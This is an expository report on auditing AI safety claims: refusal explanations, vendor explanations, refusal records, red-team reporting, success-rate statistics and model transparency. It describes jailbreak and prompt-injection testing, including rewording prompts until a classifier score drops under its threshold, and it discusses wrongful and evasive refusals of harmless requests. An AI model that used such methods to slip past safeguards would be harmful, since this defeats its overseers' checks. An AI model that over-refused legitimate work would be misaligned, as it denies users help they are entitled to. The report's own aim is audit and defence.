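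In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested stated reasons directly. Models chose between candidates, such as films, from short profiles, then named one candidate they had ruled out and the fact its profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B said it had ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death, and it chose that film once the profile did. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change the choice.

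About 32% of the specific reasons were wrong because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. In one set of tests on three models, supplying the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). A second set with different models and a third with more candidates showed no significant difference of this kind. The strongest result was unrelated to the reason's content. An irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

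These were small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and they were choosing films and people, not refusing dangerous requests. The leading models may explain themselves better. Still, the results give auditors good reason to test a model's explanation before accepting it. Written reasoning has a similar weakness. Earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, which Rastogi cites, showed that it can omit an influence on the answer.

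An auditor with ordinary access can adapt the experiment to refusals. Suppose the assistant declines the question about household cleaners "because you haven't said why you need this". The auditor resends it 100 times with a reason added, and 100 times with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If refusals fall from 90% to 40% with the added reason but only to 85% with the irrelevant sentence, the assistant's stated reason probably mattered. If refusals fall to 40% in both cases, almost any change in wording would have had the same effect.

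Auditors often can't get a model's full reasoning by asking for it. Anthropic's classifiers can block requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, though customers may ask for a short explanation or read a summary. An auditor without a special agreement therefore has to rely on these explanations and summaries, which are weaker evidence than the full reasoning.

### Explanations that reduce the number of queries

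A vendor could supply its own explanation, computed from the classifier or model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyzes how much such explanations help an auditor determine whether a feature is "sensitive", meaning that changing it alone changes the decision for at least one input. In the paper's setup, the vendor keeps the model secret and returns a decision and an explanation for each query.

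Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs. If 1% of all pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, one such explanation is enough to show an auditor which features the classifier ignores. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so its decision is the sign of *w*·*x* + *b*. The boundary between the two decisions is flat, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular. The nearest counterfactual *x*′ therefore satisfies *x*′ − *x* = *kw* for some number *k*, and a feature that is the same in *x* and *x*′ has a weight of zero. Suppose a linear filter combines a danger score, the account's past violations and the length of the message.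 If the nearest request that would have passed has a lower danger score and fewer violations but the same length, then length doesn't affect any of the filter's decisions.

Anchor explanations can be much less useful. An anchor describes a region around the input in which the decision stays the same, such as "any request with a danger score above 0.8". In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from the region beyond the decision itself, and the number of queries needed grows with the number of features, much as it would without explanations. Typical anchors did better in the experiments. On one census dataset, they let the auditor estimate the classifier's weights more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

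A decision tree reaches its decision through a series of questions, and the explanation is the path through the tree. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree. But on a credit dataset with a tree of 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

All these results assume the vendor's explanations are true. An auditor can partly check a counterfactual by submitting it to the model, though proving that no nearer one exists can be very hard. Checking an anchor to within a margin *Δ* takes on the order of 1/*Δ*² samples, while testing random pairs takes only about 1/*Δ*. At a margin of 1%, that is roughly 10,000 samples compared with 100. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who strongly suspects the vendor of lying should ignore anchors and test pairs.

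Language models and modern safety classifiers are not linear, so one counterfactual cannot show how they treat a feature across all inputs. An auditor can still check the counterfactual itself. For example, it takes one query to test the claim that "the same request without the words 'at home' would have passed". The explanation in Anthropic's example of a refusal, "It could enable cyber harm", does not identify a query that the auditor could use to test it.

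### Wrongful and uneven refusals

A system can meet the 99% claim and still refuse many harmless requests. Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger its classifiers. As of September 2026, it charges for refusals that arrive before any output if they concern biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract reasoning, because it measures low volumes of false positives in those categories. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity or general harms, which suggests that wrongful refusals are more common there. An auditor should ask for the measurements behind these billing rules.

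Any such measurement depends on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human graders to include answers that seem helpful but withhold the core information. Suppose an assistant flatly refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless requests and gives evasive advice on another 60. Its rate of wrongful refusals is 2%, or 8% if evasive answers count. Some cases are also matters of judgement. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of "blind refusal", in which models declined to help people evade rules, whether the rules were just, unjust or absurd.

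Refusals may also fall unevenly on different users. One customer, in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, reported significantly more false positives in French than in English. That is a single complaint, but an auditor could test it with pairs of the kind that Yadav and colleagues describe. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 harmless requests in both languages. The system refuses 20 in both, 30 only in French and 12 only in English. Pairs with the same outcome do not help to show a difference, so the auditor compares the 30 with the 12:

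*z* = (30 − 12)/√(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large value. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared the two overall refusal rates, 5.0% and 3.2%, *z* would be only about 2.0.

An auditor can use the same design to compare groups, by changing only a name or a description of the person, and political positions, by asking for the best case for and against the same policy. The auditor also needs a control, because Rastogi's results show that an irrelevant edit can change a decision. Pairs of English paraphrases would show how often rewording alone changes a decision.

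The source of each refusal also matters. If the French refusals come from a classifier, the vendor might fix them by retraining it or adjusting its threshold, without changing the model. Some refusals may not be safety decisions. Google uses the code "OTHER" for blocks that fit none of its listed reasons, and notes beside it that the Gemini API does not support every language.

### What a refusal record should hold

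The table lists the fields that an auditor needs for each refusal, with an invented example.

| Field | Invented entry | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Input classifier | Credit the block to the right part of the system |
| Rule | Toxic gases | Judge whether the request really falls under the rule |
| Score | 0.83 | Find the close calls |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Estimate how many refusals a small adjustment would reverse |
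| Policy version | 1 October 2026 | Separate a change in the rules from a change in the requests |
| Trigger | Third line of an uploaded file | Recognise blocks that the user's own words did not cause |
| Components that did not run | Model, output classifier | Identify behaviour that the test did not measure |

Google Cloud comes closest to providing the first five. When a customer turns on its adjustable filters, a blocked answer comes with a category and scores, and the customer already knows the threshold because they set it. Google does not update these filters for a model version it has already released, so the model version also identifies the filter. The example responses in the other vendors' documentation include no policy version. An auditor's own software can record some of the rest. For example, UK AISI's testing tool has a field for every category that triggered a refusal, as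 well as the main one.

#### Whether explanations help attackers

Vendors have a serious reason to keep scores and thresholds private. An attacker whose request scores 0.95 could reword it, keep each change that lowers the score, and stop when it falls below the 0.80 threshold. With a plain refusal, the attacker learns only that the attempt failed. The XAudit result supports this concern, because the single counterfactual that answers the auditor's question about a linear filter also reveals the relative weights of all the filter's features. Anthropic charges for some refusals specifically to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

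But the risk depends on the topic and on who receives the explanation. Google already shows cloud customers its scores for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. A classifier for biological weapons needs more protection, and an auditor can accept conditions that a vendor could not impose on the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, access to only the material the job requires, and a record of which files the auditor opened.

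The vendor can also make misuse harder by releasing the scores only after the last prompt. An auditor can wait until then, but an attacker needs each score before writing the next attempt. Even a dishonest auditor therefore cannot use the scores to refine an attack during the test, and the vendor can change the thresholds before the audit report appears.

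## What a useful red-team report contains

A red-team report has to describe how the testers searched for failures as well as what they found, because a short list of failures could mean a strong system or a weak search.

Four published guides cover much of what a red-team report needs, although none deals mainly with red-teaming. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, refined with feedback from 23 experts. It warns that the criteria are not sufficient for red-teaming. They also cover only reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test can meet all of them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) focuses on the context of a test, such as who the auditors were, what resources they had and who paid them. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,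 Evaluation and Science excludes red-teaming, but its advice on graders and record-keeping still applies. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) adds advice on what to keep private.

The table combines their advice into ten items.

| Item | What the report should give | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and scope | The kind of attacker, their goal, and the harms that the testers left out | Whether the result covers the harm that concerns the reader |
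| Snapshot and safeguards | The exact version, the dates, and which filters were on | Whether customers use the system that the testers attacked |
| Testers | Their skill, hours and pay, and how the vendor chose them | Whether a better or more independent team would have found more |
| Access | What the testers could see, change and retry | Whether a real attacker would have an easier or harder time |
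| Attempts per goal | The number of tries for each forbidden result | What a persistent attacker could achieve |
| Grader | The definition of a failure, and the grader's measured error | Whether the number of failures is right |
| All results | Every attempt, including failed attacks and abandoned runs | The failure rate |
| Severity | The harm that each successful attack would make possible | Whether the failures matter |
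| Fixes and retests | What the vendor changed, and how the new version did against new attacks | Whether the faults are still there |
| Withheld material | The kind and amount, and who has seen it | Whether the public part is representative |

### The attacker, the version and the safeguards

McCaslin and colleagues want a threat model to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI ability that would help the attacker. Their sample text describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A report supporting the claim that "our assistant blocks 99% of harmful requests" needs the same detail, because safeguards that stop a curious teenager may not stop a trained chemist. ISED also wants evaluators to make clear whether a test simulates someone who asks once or someone who asks in hundreds of different ways.

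A report should also state what result would have changed the vendor's decision, and whether the vendor chose that threshold before the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic's November system card on this point. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model did not cross Anthropic's next danger threshold, but asks what estimate would have shown that it did. A vendor that never sets a number can always decide that the latest increase was too small to matter. The vendor behind the 99% claim could commit in advance to delaying its release if the system answers more than 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts.

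Different parts of a report can test a model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the tests of hacking ability used Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. The red-teaming used Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and the tests of harmful requests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Anthropic labels each configuration, but anyone who quotes a number without its label could easily attribute it to the wrong product. A report needs results both with and without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that if a vendor tests only with safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

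Staufer and colleagues recommend stating what would make a report obsolete, such as further training or a change in a system's components. None of the 20 evaluation reports they examined did so. Anthropic's card, dated 1 September 2026, would soon have needed such a statement, because Anthropic announced the next version ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

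### Testers, hours and access

Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 reports that vendors and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025, and found that information about the testers was often missing. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, and three described their background. Seven stated what access, computing power or time the auditors had. Only three covered how the vendor selected the auditors, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and those three mostly described the people who took the same test for comparison with the model, rather than the auditors. Experts the researchers interviewed said that people currently judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work.

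A useful red-team report states how many hours the testers spent, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is when the testers find nothing. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks. If testers of this skill could find one every 25 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 74 hours (e^(−74/25) ≈ 0.05). The result is good evidence against a system that such testers could break every ten hours, but weak evidence against one that would take them 100. This calculation assumes a steady rate of discovery, but real testers may speed up as they learn about the system or slow down as they run out of ideas.

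Testers can have it easier or harder than real attackers. A vendor that exempts testers from account suspensions lets them continue long after it would have banned a customer. But testers who stop after two weeks have less time than a criminal group, and testers under contract may avoid methods a criminal would use. The firms that red-teamed Fable 5.1 worked under contract to Anthropic, so they count as second parties in the FLARE-AI classification.

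### How precise a success rate is

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Suppose the 99% claim comes from a test in which the assistant answered 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts. A different set of 1,000 similar prompts might have produced 6 answers or 15. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

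(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 10 in 1,000, this gives about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true block rate could plausibly be from 98.2% to 99.5%. If the vendor had used only 100 prompts and the assistant had answered one, the vendor could still advertise 99% on its website, but the interval for the success rate would be about 0.2% to 5.4%. ISED calls for such an interval in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the interval is 74% to 89%.

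A report of no successful attacks needs a confidence interval too. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of 300 independent failures in a row is about 5%, so an auditor who sees no success in 300 tries cannot rule out a rate close to 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but red-teamers often write many variations on a few ideas. Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 50 ideas with 20 variations each. If one variation works, the others are more likely to work, so they add less information than new ideas would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per idea and *ρ* measures how similar the results for the same idea are. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.3, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 149 independent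 ones, and the interval around 1% widens to roughly 0.2% to 4.2%. A report should therefore give the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of prompts.

Even the wider interval accounts only for chance variation among the kinds of attacks the testers tried, not for methods they didn't think of.

### Several attempts at the same goal

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

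In practice, the attempts are rarely independent. Some goals are much easier to reach than others, and a model that firmly refuses a request will probably refuse it again. Suppose that attempts succeed half the time on 20 of 1,000 goals and never on the other 980. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but repeated attempts add very little.

| Tries per goal | Goals reached if every try has a 1% chance | Goals reached if only 20 in 1,000 are reachable |
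|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. People learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first, and an attack that works on one goal may work on many others. But a vendor that detects repeated attempts and suspends the account reduces the attacker's chances. Testers have to make all 100 attempts because nobody can reliably calculate their result from the result of one.

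A summary that gives one success rate and one number of attempts can be ambiguous. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, reports that prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads while working) had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, at 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the defence is very strong. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios against Fable 5 and 99% against Opus 4.8.

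The International Network's guidance recommends that evaluators document how they combine attempts, and mentions pass@k, which counts a goal as reached if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A red-team report could give the share of goals reached within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. For the 99% claim, those three numbers would be more useful than a more precise single rate.

### Grader error

With thousands of answers to check, the grader is usually a language model. Two numbers describe its accuracy: sensitivity (another name for recall), which is the share of real failures that it catches, and specificity, the share of acceptable answers that it correctly passes. The failure rate that the grader reports is a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

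observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 3% of answers as failures, the true failure rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. In a test with 1,000 prompts, about 13 answers would be real failures. The grader would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 20 acceptable answers, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

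The correction can also lower the vendor's figure. If a grader never flags an acceptable answer but misses half of the failures, an observed failure rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%, and the vendor's 99% should be 98%.

An auditor also needs to know how many answers people checked to measure the grader's error. If they checked 200 acceptable answers and the grader passed 196, the estimated specificity is the 98% used above, but the 95% interval runs from about 95.0% to 99.2%. At 99.2%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.8% instead of 1.3%. At 97%, it would be zero, and below that the formula gives an impossible negative rate. A report that gives the corrected rate without this range makes the rate look much more certain than it is.

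When failures are rare, it is often better for people to read every answer the grader flags. In this example, they would read 30 answers and remove all the false alarms. Finding the failures the grader missed takes much more work, because only about 3 of the 970 answers it passed would be failures.

The International Network recommends checking a model's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and reporting how often they agree. Testers can also choose goals that software can verify. In Anthropic's internal attack test, a program checks whether the attacker has achieved a concrete goal on a simulated computer. Such checks work well for hacking but not for advice about poisons, where the danger depends on how accurate and complete the answer is.

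The grader may also be the model under test. In ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests in Anthropic's card, the evaluated model judges whether its own exploit used the intended vulnerability. The risk is limited because the model must first capture a secret code, which is hard to fake, and the test's designers checked this kind of judging against experts' verdicts. Still, a different model would be a better judge.

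### Failed attacks and selective results

The report has to include failed attacks, because ten successful ones could come from 1,000 attempts or from 50,000. An auditor can also rerun the failed attacks on the next version of the model to see whether any now work.

A vendor can also mislead readers by reporting only its best test, or only part of a test. When evaluators use only part of a test, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to give the size of the full test and explain how the evaluators chose the part. The International Network considers it good practice for evaluators to preregister their work, which means writing down and approving their experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work on the model.

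Preregistration suits a fixed set of prompts better than a creative search, because red-teamers cannot list in advance the ideas they will have while searching. The team can still set its goals, hours, definition of success and stopping rule beforehand. It can then report planned attempts separately from improvised ones and calculate rates only from the planned ones.

### Severity and the rules for counting

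A single attack that works on every dangerous topic is worse than ten that each produce one mildly harmful sentence. Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find them. The company says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

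Judgements of severity can change the headline result, as they did in Trajectory Labs' tests. The testers had to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software vulnerabilities, and they reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. According to Anthropic's card, a review of the transcripts found that Fable 5.1 had given only answers that company policy allows. One candidate was ordinary defensive work, and six others produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers obtained a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

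| What counts as a success | Number |
|---|---|
| The testers reported a candidate break | 11 |
| The testers obtained a working exploit, with help from another model | 4 |
| The testers obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | 0 |

All three numbers are accurate, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough detail to work them out. But a real attacker can use two models, so the four cases matter if Fable 5.1 made them possible. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. An auditor could test this by giving the same four tasks to the weaker model alone. Fable 5.1 added little if the weaker model succeeds. If it fails, the four cases should probably count against Fable 5.1, even though each of Fable 5.1's answers was within policy.

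The passage in the card does not name the reviewer of the transcripts. When a vendor reclassifies the findings of testers it paid, the report should say who decided this and whether the testers agreed. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want reports to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

### Fixes and retests

Vendors usually fix the attacks that red-teamers find, so a report can be out of date by the time it appears. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a mitigation and retests.

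Retesting with the same prompts can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the vendor behind the 99% claim trains its classifier on the ten prompts that the assistant answered, then repeats the test and blocks all 1,000. If the classifier has learned to recognise only those ten, the assistant could still answer 1% of new prompts. The International Network warns against a similar mistake in capability tests and recommends using one set of items to adjust the test and another for the final results. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the items for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test.

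An auditor could apply the same idea to fixes by giving the vendor seven of the ten successful attacks and withholding three. If the vendor's fix also stops those three, it probably does more than block particular wordings. Until the vendor sees the withheld attacks, it cannot work directly on the weaknesses they exploit, so the auditor should withhold only the less dangerous attacks and hand them over soon after the retest.

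The retest should include harmless requests too, in case the fix blocks every question about chemistry.

### Two vendors' results compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both published red-team results for new models in September 2026. The table compares what they reported about hacking safeguards, using Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra. The details of OpenAI's retests are from its Astra system card, and the computing time is from its GPT-5.6 card, released in July.

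| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Part tested | The model with its safeguards on | Refusals, which OpenAI presents as an improvement in the model itself |
| Human and outside testing | Trajectory Labs: about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; 10a Labs: over 6,700 prompts | Internal and external jailbreak testing |
| Automated attacks | Up to 400 calls per session, with eight runs per model | New rounds with the latest internal attackers; over 700,000 GPU hours for the earlier GPT-5.6 |
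| Main result | No universal jailbreak; useful answers to 2 of 200 queries in a test by Gray Swan | Refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Comparison with earlier models | Reran four models after changing the tasks | Retested jailbreaks from earlier periods |

These results do not show that Fable 5.1 is safer, even though 2 in 200 is lower than 8.5%, because the two companies used different prompts and tested different parts of their systems. OpenAI's set consists of jailbreaks, which people design to get past safeguards. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, which may stop some requests that the model does not refuse.

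OpenAI's figure is more useful for comparing its own models. The share of requests the model did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. An auditor would ask whether OpenAI had used any of the same jailbreaks in training, to judge how far this improvement extends to new attacks.

Gray Swan used 200 queries, half of them harmful and half dual-use, meaning they could serve good or bad purposes. Its automated attacker got useful information for 2 of the 100 dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. The 95% interval for the dual-use queries is about 0.5% to 7%, and the true rate for the harmful ones could still be about 3%. Anthropic's description does not give the number of tries per query, so readers cannot tell how persistent the attacker was.

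The measures of effort are also hard to compare. Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests in 74 hours come to one every 41 seconds, which suggests that software sent many of them or that each was a small step in a longer attack. Anthropic does not give the total number of tasks, so readers can't calculate the attempts per goal. OpenAI reports its automated search as 700,000 hours on a standard data-centre chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. That is a very large search, but the number of attacks it represents depends on the size of the attacking model and the length of each attempt. Both vendors' figures would be easier to use if the vendors also reported the number of goals and the attempts made on each.

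Anthropic's card is a good example of how to handle a changed test. Since its previous report, the company had removed two tasks from its automated attack test, added seven and upgraded one of its graders. Scores from the old and new versions would not be comparable, so it reran the test on all four models it was comparing. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. A vendor that changes its test without rerunning the older models can make a new model look better by choosing easier tasks.

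### What has to stay private

Parts of a red-team report would help attackers. They can reuse the full text of a successful attack until the vendor fixes the weakness, and a model's answer about making a weapon stays dangerous even after the fix. Test prompts may also need to stay private so that vendors do not train on them. ISED thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test set to reduce this risk substantially.

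The Canadian paper suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the problems. A report on the 99% claim could have a public summary and a full version for auditors.

| Item | Public summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Number in each category, and a safe example | Every prompt, with an ID number |
| Results | Successes, attempts and confidence intervals | The transcript and verdict for every attempt |
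| Successful attacks | Number of distinct attacks, and the severity of each | The steps needed to reproduce them |
| Grader | Error rates and the number of answers checked | The grader's instructions and the human verdicts |
| Withheld material | The amount, and the reason for each category | The reason for each item |

Block rates alone can help an attacker. If the summary shows that the assistant blocks 99.8% of requests about explosives but only 93% of those about poisons, attackers learn that requests about poisons are more likely to get through. The vendor could reasonably delay that breakdown until it has fixed the weakness, as long as it publishes the overall rate and says that the breakdown will follow.

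Careful redaction can preserve a lot of information. In one sample text, McCaslin and colleagues replace a dangerous answer with placeholders that give the number of steps removed and their approximate length. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty, so a reader learns that it is fairly typical without seeing the dangerous details.

#### Linking the two versions

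Readers of the summary need some assurance that it matches the full report. McCaslin and colleagues let a vendor leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party writes a statement about them for the public report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes. For the 99% claim, a useful statement would confirm that the institute read all 1,000 transcripts, that the totals match the summary, and that everything withheld is dangerous. Without that last check, a vendor could use safety as an excuse to remove embarrassing results.

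The vendor can also publish a hash of the full report alongside the summary, so that an auditor or a court can later check that the full report hasn't changed. Using the same ID numbers in both versions would let an auditor trace each figure in the summary to the transcripts behind it. The auditor would still need the run counts and raw logs to check that the full report was complete.

Anthropic published its August 2026 *Risk Report* in redacted form, with a section on the scope of the redactions. A red-team report could go further by marking each redaction with the amount of text removed, the reason, and the name of an outside reader who has seen the removed text.

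## How documentation differs from marketing material

A vendor can print the same 99% figure on a product page, in a system card and in a red-team report, but the figure's value to an auditor depends on what the vendor publishes with it. Documentation includes the model version, method, conditions, limits and unfavourable results, so that a reader with enough access could repeat the work and find out if the claim is false. Marketing material presents the results that favour the product and leaves out the details a reader would need to test them.

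This test identifies claims that people can check, whether or not the claims are true. A fully documented figure may be wrong because the vendor ran a poor test or invented the numbers, but an auditor can discover that. An advertising slogan may be true, but the vendor can defend it against almost any result by saying that it meant something else.

### The 99% claim with its documentation

The vendor behind the claim "our assistant blocks 99% of harmful requests" could have published this invented version instead:

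> On 3 October 2026, we sent 1,000 harmful prompts in English to assistant-2026-09-14 in the consumer app, with both classifiers on. Two people graded every answer against our published definition of a harmful answer. With one try per prompt, the assistant gave no harmful answer to 990 prompts (95% interval 98.2% to 99.5%). With ten tries per prompt, it gave no harmful answer to 960. With the classifiers off and one try per prompt, it gave no harmful answer to 700. The assistant also refused or evaded 80 of 1,000 harmless requests. We did not test images, long conversations or other languages.

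| Line of the test | The slogan | The documented version |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Our assistant" | A named snapshot, in one app, on one date |
| Method | None | 1,000 prompts, two human graders, a published definition |
| Conditions | None | English, both classifiers on, one try or ten |
| Limits | None | An interval, and three things the vendor did not test |
| Unfavourable results | None | 96% at ten tries, 70% without classifiers, 8% of harmless requests refused or evaded |

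Suppose an auditor repeats the test on the same snapshot with 1,000 similar prompts and gets 30 harmful answers instead of 10. The formula used earlier to compare two endpoints gives a *z* of about 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the vendor has to account for the difference. The same 30 answers would prove little against the slogan, because the vendor could reply that it had tested a newer version or that its customers send easier requests.

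The documented version is about 100 words, short enough to fit on a product page under the slogan. It still leaves out the prompts, which an auditor would need to judge whether they were too easy.

### Both kinds of claim in one system card

A system card can contain both documentation and marketing, so an auditor has to apply the test to each claim separately. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes a passage by METR (2026) on how well Mythos 5.1 can do AI research. METR calls the assessment preliminary and lists its evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and 10 business days of API access with visible reasoning. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. A reader can see how much of the evidence came from the vendor and discount the conclusion accordingly.

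The same card reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and it includes the severity scale and the hours that outside testers spent, so readers can judge the finding. In an advertisement without those details, the claim would be marketing, because "no evidence" could mean that nobody had looked. The card's Gray Swan result is harder to judge because it is reported without the number of tries per query.

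### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in a 2019 paper. The card would be a page or two long and would cover a trained model's intended uses, the data used to test it, its known weaknesses, and its accuracy for different groups of people. One of their examples was a program that only detected smiles in photographs, so a reader could learn a lot about it from a short table of error rates.

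OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described red-teaming and the changes made in response. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method from the accompanying technical report, citing competition and safety. Vendors' documents have since become much longer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts Anthropic's August 2026 report at 186 pages. A longer document may still give a number without the details needed to check it.

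### How much of the public record passes

#### Evaluation Cards

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks into one database and checked whether each result came with the minimum settings needed to rerun the test. These were the temperature and the maximum answer length for an ordinary benchmark, plus the surrounding software, the plan for the test and its limits for tests of agents.

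Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits.

In 180 cases, a vendor and an outside party both reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside reports included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the vendor reports included 0.0%. The sample is small, and the outside reports also left out most settings. The study covers only what was entered in the database, so a setting that a vendor published in a long PDF could count as missing. The figures are therefore better evidence of what readers can easily find than of what vendors have disclosed.

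Missing settings matter more because readers can rarely compare two reports of the same result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the database's 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. But without the settings, a reader can't tell whether chance, a different temperature or a mistake explains the gap.

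Readers can't always tell from a benchmark's name what a score covers. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to an outside benchmarking firm's report of its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of that test. A vendor that prints only "MATH: 99.4%" omits the information a reader needs to look for the right result.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

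*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to the handling of misuse. The average score was about 41.

| Company | Model assessed | Score | Submitted its own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Yes |
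| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | No |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | No |

The average score was 58 in 2024, but the drop since then overstates how much companies changed. The 2025 edition replaced 55 of the 100 questions and left nine unchanged. Several of the revised questions are stricter, and the list of companies is different. Comparing the drops between companies is more informative, since all of them faced the new questions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy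 use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Several of the questions concern outside access:

| Item | What earns the point | What an auditor still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher credits | Disclosing how outsiders can get free use of the model | How many applicants receive any |
| Specialized access | Disclosing whether some outsiders get deeper access | How deep it is, and who gets it |
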